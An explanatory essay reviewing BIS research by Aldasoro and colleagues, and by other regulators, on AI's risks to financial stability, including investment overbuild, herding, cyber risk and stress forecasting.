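In their July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues no longer call the risks moderate. They warn that overly optimistic expectations could lead to overinvestment, badly directed capital and weaker credit quality. AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and their share of bond sales by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%.

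AI firms' share of the US stock market's value rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues in *Online annex*, which uses a broad definition of AI firms covering 298 listed companies worldwide. If AI stocks lost half their value and all others held steady, the US market would fall by 20%, compared with 12% in 2022. Households that had been spending more because their stocks had risen would then probably cut back.

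The bulletin also mentions that shares in firms that sell software by subscription fell in February 2026 because investors feared that AI would disrupt their business. Some investors feared the same for security companies after the Mythos announcement. This matters for private credit because the funds lend heavily to software firms. The BIS reports that direct lending funds have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and IT, after quadrupling that lending in five years, and that many software firms borrow from several funds at once. A fund that also lends to data centres could lose money on those loans if AI disappoints and on its software loans if AI does well.

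Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, another BIS economist, argues in *The AI investment race* (2026) that competition for a few dominant positions can lead firms to overinvest. In the paper's model, firms spend about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or around three times as much where demand responds less to price.

A simpler contest than the paper's shows why. Five firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If the others each spend $16 billion, the fifth also does best by spending $16 billion, so together they spend $80 billion. Each extra dollar a firm spends lowers the others' chances of winning, an externality that the firm ignores because the loss falls on them. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, the firms will have spent $80 billion competing for it. Real AI spending also creates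 useful capacity, so only part of it goes to waste.

Debt makes the bust worse in Rungcharoenkitkul's model. Firms that can't repay their debts have to sell specialised hardware when few others want it, which lowers its price and increases everyone's losses. Circular financing, in which a chip maker buys a stake in an AI company that then commits to buying the chip maker's products, can spread the damage further. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

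Rungcharoenkitkul and the January bulletin seem to disagree about the boom's size because they measure it differently. Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with its own level before the boom, and says the build-out is "on track to outgrow every previous episode only three years in", in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. In the bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues compare investment with GDP. Investment that starts small can multiply quickly and still be a small part of the economy. The GDP measure is better for judging how much spending would disappear in a bust, while the growth multiple is a better indication of how little time lenders have had to learn which projects pay. The figure of 1.5 is less secure than either, because it depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market.

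### How the earnings test stands

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Few companies have ever grown that fast, and this growth is strong evidence that customers will pay for AI.

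Anthropic's costs also grew. It made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and its revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the previous quarter. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. But the adjusted profit margin, which excludes those charges and pay in shares, still fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

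Anthropic is replacing those purchases with long-term contracts and has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though far fewer if the company keeps growing quickly. The BIS had warned in June about firms responding to shortages this way, because those that lock in capacity for years have to keep paying for it even if demand is lower than expected.

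OpenAI was further from passing the test. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume it will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and suppliers such as Oracle depend on it to honour them. A fund that had lent money for a data centre built for OpenAI would get little help from Anthropic's growth unless Anthropic or someone else wanted to rent the data centre.

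## What Aldasoro recommends, and how other central banks compare

In *Intelligent financial system*, Aldasoro and colleagues propose that regulators step in only where a risk from AI is an externality and threatens a goal such as financial stability, competition, privacy or consumer protection, and leave the rest to markets. A bank with a clumsy chatbot loses customers, so it already has a reason to improve the chatbot. But a bank that picks the same AI supplier as its rivals makes it more likely that they all fail together, and it bears only a small part of the damage if they do.

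The rule is hard to apply. Aldasoro and colleagues leave "technology adoption risks" to the market, for instance, but a tool that is harmless at one bank can be dangerous if fifty adopt it. A regulator therefore has to know how many firms have made the same choice before deciding whether to intervene. The authors also want regulators to act before problems grow, which means judging externalities that nobody has seen yet.

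### Principles and measures

The paper lists eight principles that recur in European, American, Chinese and international frameworks. AI should benefit society and the environment, be transparent, fair, secure and reliable, and protect privacy. People should oversee its critical decisions, and whoever builds or uses it should be accountable for the results. These principles are not specific to finance, and none of them addresses how similar one firm's AI is to another's.

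The concrete measures address the systemic problem more directly. Aldasoro and colleagues want supervisors to be able to see what AI agents are doing and where. Outside auditors would examine models before firms use them, and firms would share information about incidents. Regulators would set "red lines" for AI, clarify who is liable for damage, and make sure firms can switch providers. The authors took most of these ideas from existing regulations and proposals, and acknowledge that much of this still needs testing.

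In *Financial intelligence*, the short brief from December 2024, Aldasoro and colleagues suggest stress tests that vary how widely firms use AI, how capable it is and how similar their models are. Of their recommendations, this one is aimed most directly at herding. Such a test would use real portfolios to measure how much further prices fall when more firms follow the same rule, as in the earlier example of the ten funds. It would work only if regulators already knew which firms used which models.

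The 2024 paper gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about loans, checks applicants' identity and creditworthiness, and emails them personal offers. Aldasoro and colleagues emphasise coordinated governance, technical documentation and monitoring after launch. Under their other measures, an outside auditor might check whether the chatbot unfairly rejects some groups, and the bank might try it with a few customers first and tell other banks about serious errors.

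These steps mainly protect the borrowers and the bank. But suppose twenty banks buy the same chatbot, and it becomes more cautious about lending after bad economic news. If one bank rejects an applicant, the other nineteen probably will too. An audit at a single bank wouldn't reveal this, but a stress test across all twenty might. Banks that could easily switch models would be able to replace the chatbot.

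The paper's 2024 survey of AI laws is out of date. It presents President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a shift towards oversight in the United States, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which the paper describes as newly approved, became law in mid-2024. A code for AI providers followed, but Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), that some providers were unwilling to sign it. They also point out that the AI Act and the AI laws of US states mostly protect individuals, which is not enough to deal with systemic risk. A Chinese rule from 2018, included in the survey, does address systemic risk by requiring financial institutions to file their algorithms with the authorities and to intervene manually where the algorithms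 could amplify market swings.

### Why firms that share code look for too few flaws

The externality argument is clearest in the July 2026 bulletin on cyber risk. In a made-up example, twenty banks use the same payment software, with a flaw that will cost each bank $200,000 on average if nobody finds it. A thorough search costs $1 million. Finding the flaw would save the banks $4 million in total, but a bank that paid for the whole search itself would spend $1 million to save $200,000, so each bank waits for another to do it. If they split the bill, each pays $50,000 to save $200,000.

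Aldasoro and colleagues use this reasoning to justify coordinated scanning and information-sharing. Software companies already offer bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting some flaws. But according to the bulletin, most bounty programmes have been cutting their payments since frontier models arrived.

The bulletin first proposes that banks, central banks, supervisors and security agencies in each country work together so that defenders get frontier models before attackers do. Defenders would use the models to find and fix flaws in their own programs, old systems, open-source code and suppliers' software. Supervisors would watch suppliers more closely and run exercises in which an attacker breaks in through a supplier and moves faster than past attackers did. Countries would also share information, although the authors expect political rivalry to limit disclosures about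 threats. In the longer term, operators of the most important payment and trading systems could help test new models before release.

Most of this relies on voluntary cooperation. The authors write that operators "could be encouraged" to join the tests, for example, and mention volunteer pilots. More scanning will also lengthen the backlog of repairs that built up later in 2026 unless someone pays for fixes. The externality argument applies at least as strongly to fixing flaws as to finding them, because the maintainers of a free program that a thousand banks use get almost none of the benefit when they repair it.

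### What authorities can do with AI themselves

Aldasoro and colleagues think regulators may have to use AI because they will need it to process the data that financial firms produce. AI suits microprudential supervision, the oversight of individual firms, where it could help predict which banks will fail, spot market manipulation and automate routine reporting. They wrote in 2024 that routine use was still far away even in this area.

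Macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, is harder. Drawing on earlier work by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, the paper describes several obstacles. Crises are rare, so a model has few to learn from, and each has its own causes. Acting on a model's findings also changes the behaviour it learned from. If regulators restrict one kind of loan because it preceded past crises, lenders may move to another kind that was not in the model's data. And a goal such as "maintaining financial stability" is too vague for software to pursue safely. Aldasoro and colleagues hope that future systems will overcome some of these obstacles by learning from individual transactions and simulated crises.

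Aldasoro has since tested a narrower use. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast stress in the US markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They built a daily stress index for each market from 2003 onwards. Each index combines measures of how much prices swing, how hard it is to trade, and how far prices that should match have drifted apart. They then forecast the indices three to twelve months ahead.

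They wanted to know how bad conditions could plausibly get, so they forecast the whole range of outcomes, including the 90th percentile, the level that stress should exceed only one time in ten. The standard way to score such a forecast is

loss = 0.9 × (actual − forecast) if stress turns out higher than forecast

loss = 0.1 × (forecast − actual) if it turns out lower

A forecast that is one point too low therefore costs nine times as much as one that is a point too high.

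The researchers compared three methods. The simplest predicts a market's stress only from that market's past stress. The second adds 44 other predictors in a linear equation. It did worse than the simple method over long horizons because it had fitted quirks of the past. For government bonds a year ahead, its forecasting loss was 18% higher than the simple method's. The third is a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort the data through yes-or-no questions. It did best. For foreign exchange three months ahead, its loss at the 90th percentile was 27% lower than the simple method's.

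The authors used Shapley values to find out what drove the forecasts. These values divide a prediction among the predictors according to how much each one changes it on average. Past stress in the same market and in the others influenced the forecasts, as did signs that investors had overextended themselves, such as money flowing into riskier funds while markets were calm. Because Shapley values only measure how predictors affect the model's forecasts, they don't show what caused the stress.

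Crises are rare, so the paper forecasts market stress, which varies every day. But extreme stress is still rare. The index for short-term lending stayed mostly low outside the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, so the model had only two extreme episodes to learn from in that market. A supervisor would also want to know how often the model raises false alarms, which the 27% lower loss doesn't measure. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), false alarms are a common weakness of older warning models. The method looks more useful for deciding which markets to watch than for predicting the next crisis.

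### How other authorities rank the risks

Like Aldasoro, other authorities shifted their focus towards cyber risk in 2026. In June the ESRB, which oversees the whole EU financial system, adopted its formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The Bank of England also reported that summer on the risks AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

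In August Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wrote to the G20 countries as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which they set up after the 2008 crisis. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once.

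Cecchetti and colleagues had ranked the risks differently in December 2025. Of eleven features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, they put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the concentration of providers second and the similarity of models third. Malicious uses, including cyber attacks, came seventh. The order largely follows how many sources of systemic risk each feature can worsen, and they warn that a lower-ranked feature could still be more dangerous. The ranking is therefore compatible with the ESRB's later alarm.

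Cecchetti and colleagues, who cite *Intelligent financial system*, share Aldasoro's diagnosis of herding. But while Aldasoro mostly proposes examining the AI, they would mostly strengthen the firms and markets around it. They propose adjusting how much capital and cash banks must hold and making more use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Capital absorbs a bank's losses whether or not its supervisor understands the model that caused them, which is an advantage if monitoring is the biggest problem. They also propose labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that give AI providers a stake in the outcome.

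Dependence on a few providers is harder for financial authorities to reduce. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the EU's macroprudential authorities can't regulate AI providers, because most are outside the EU and none are financial institutions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does cover critical technology suppliers, but their report says it covers only cloud services. Regulators' limited power over providers also constrains Aldasoro's call for replaceable ones, since a regulator can make a bank line up a second supplier but can't create one. Pressure to act on suppliers is growing nonetheless. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in December for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on big technology companies that are poor at fixing flaws.

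The ESRB report overlaps less with Aldasoro's work on AI debt, and it mentions the high share prices of AI providers only in a footnote. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a broader agenda. In November 2026 it published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which also covers the real economy, and a separate article on cyber risk, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026).

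The positions compare as follows:

| | Risk placed first | Main proposals | Binding on firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | No ranking | Audits, visibility into agents, replaceable providers | Some would be, if lawmakers adopted them |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July 2026 | Cyber attacks, the bulletin's subject | Early access for defenders, shared scanning, supplier oversight | Mostly voluntary |
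| Cecchetti and colleagues, 2025 | Difficulty of monitoring AI | Capital and cash requirements, circuit breakers, labels | Yes, if adopted |
| ESRB warning, June 2026 | Cyber attacks, the warning's subject | Better defences and supervision | Not by itself |
| FSB chair's letter, August 2026 | Cyber attacks | Preparation for simultaneous disruption | No |

It is harder to tell how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Federal Reserve rank the risks. The IMF devoted part of its 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* to AI, but that was before cyber risk from frontier models became the main worry elsewhere. Hansen and Lee were not writing on behalf of the Federal Reserve, so their trading experiment doesn't establish its ranking.

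### Did the authorities miss the systemic problem?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, originally criticised authorities for focusing on the conduct and safety of individual firms, and cited Aldasoro and colleagues among others. The criticism was unfair to the diagnosis in *Intelligent financial system*, much of which is about herding and economic disruption, but fairer to the recommendations, because every bank could meet all eight principles while the system as a whole became more fragile.

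By July 2025 Danielsson and Uthemann had softened their position. They still wrote that most authorities preferred a slow and conservative approach, but they now listed Aldasoro's paper, along with work by the IMF, FSB, ECB and Bank of England, as evidence that several had recognised the threat to financial stability.

Their own proposals start from a model in which investors decide whether to run or stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds what the system can withstand. In the version where AI can get out faster than people, a run brings the system down if its resilience is below

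(c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the gain if no crisis comes, μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a human who runs gets out in time. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.3 with only human investors and 0.4 if half are AI systems, so a financial system that could withstand a run by 35% of investors would no longer be safe. The model assumes that AI always gets out in time. In a real crash, fast sellers may also struggle to find buyers, which would weaken the effect.

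Because such a crisis could unfold in minutes, Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to commit in advance to lending that starts automatically. If the central bank has committed to step in after prices fall by 10%, trading systems have no reason to adopt a strategy that pays off only after a 20% fall. But firms that can count on such support have less reason to keep enough cash. Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a register of the AI systems that firms use for critical functions, and direct links through which an authority's AI could query firms' AI systems about how they would respond to a shock. They are less confident than Cecchetti and colleagues about circuit breakers, because AI systems might learn to anticipate a trading halt and get around it by trading in other markets.

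Aldasoro's later work answers part of the original criticism. The stress tests proposed in December 2024 would measure similarity across firms, the 2025 forecasts cover whole markets, and the cyber bulletin is about losses that individual firms ignore. None of this work covers what a central bank should do once AI systems are selling together. The 2024 principles call for human judgement in critical decisions, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that people can supervise trading at machine speed, or that competing firms will keep people involved if it slows the firms down.
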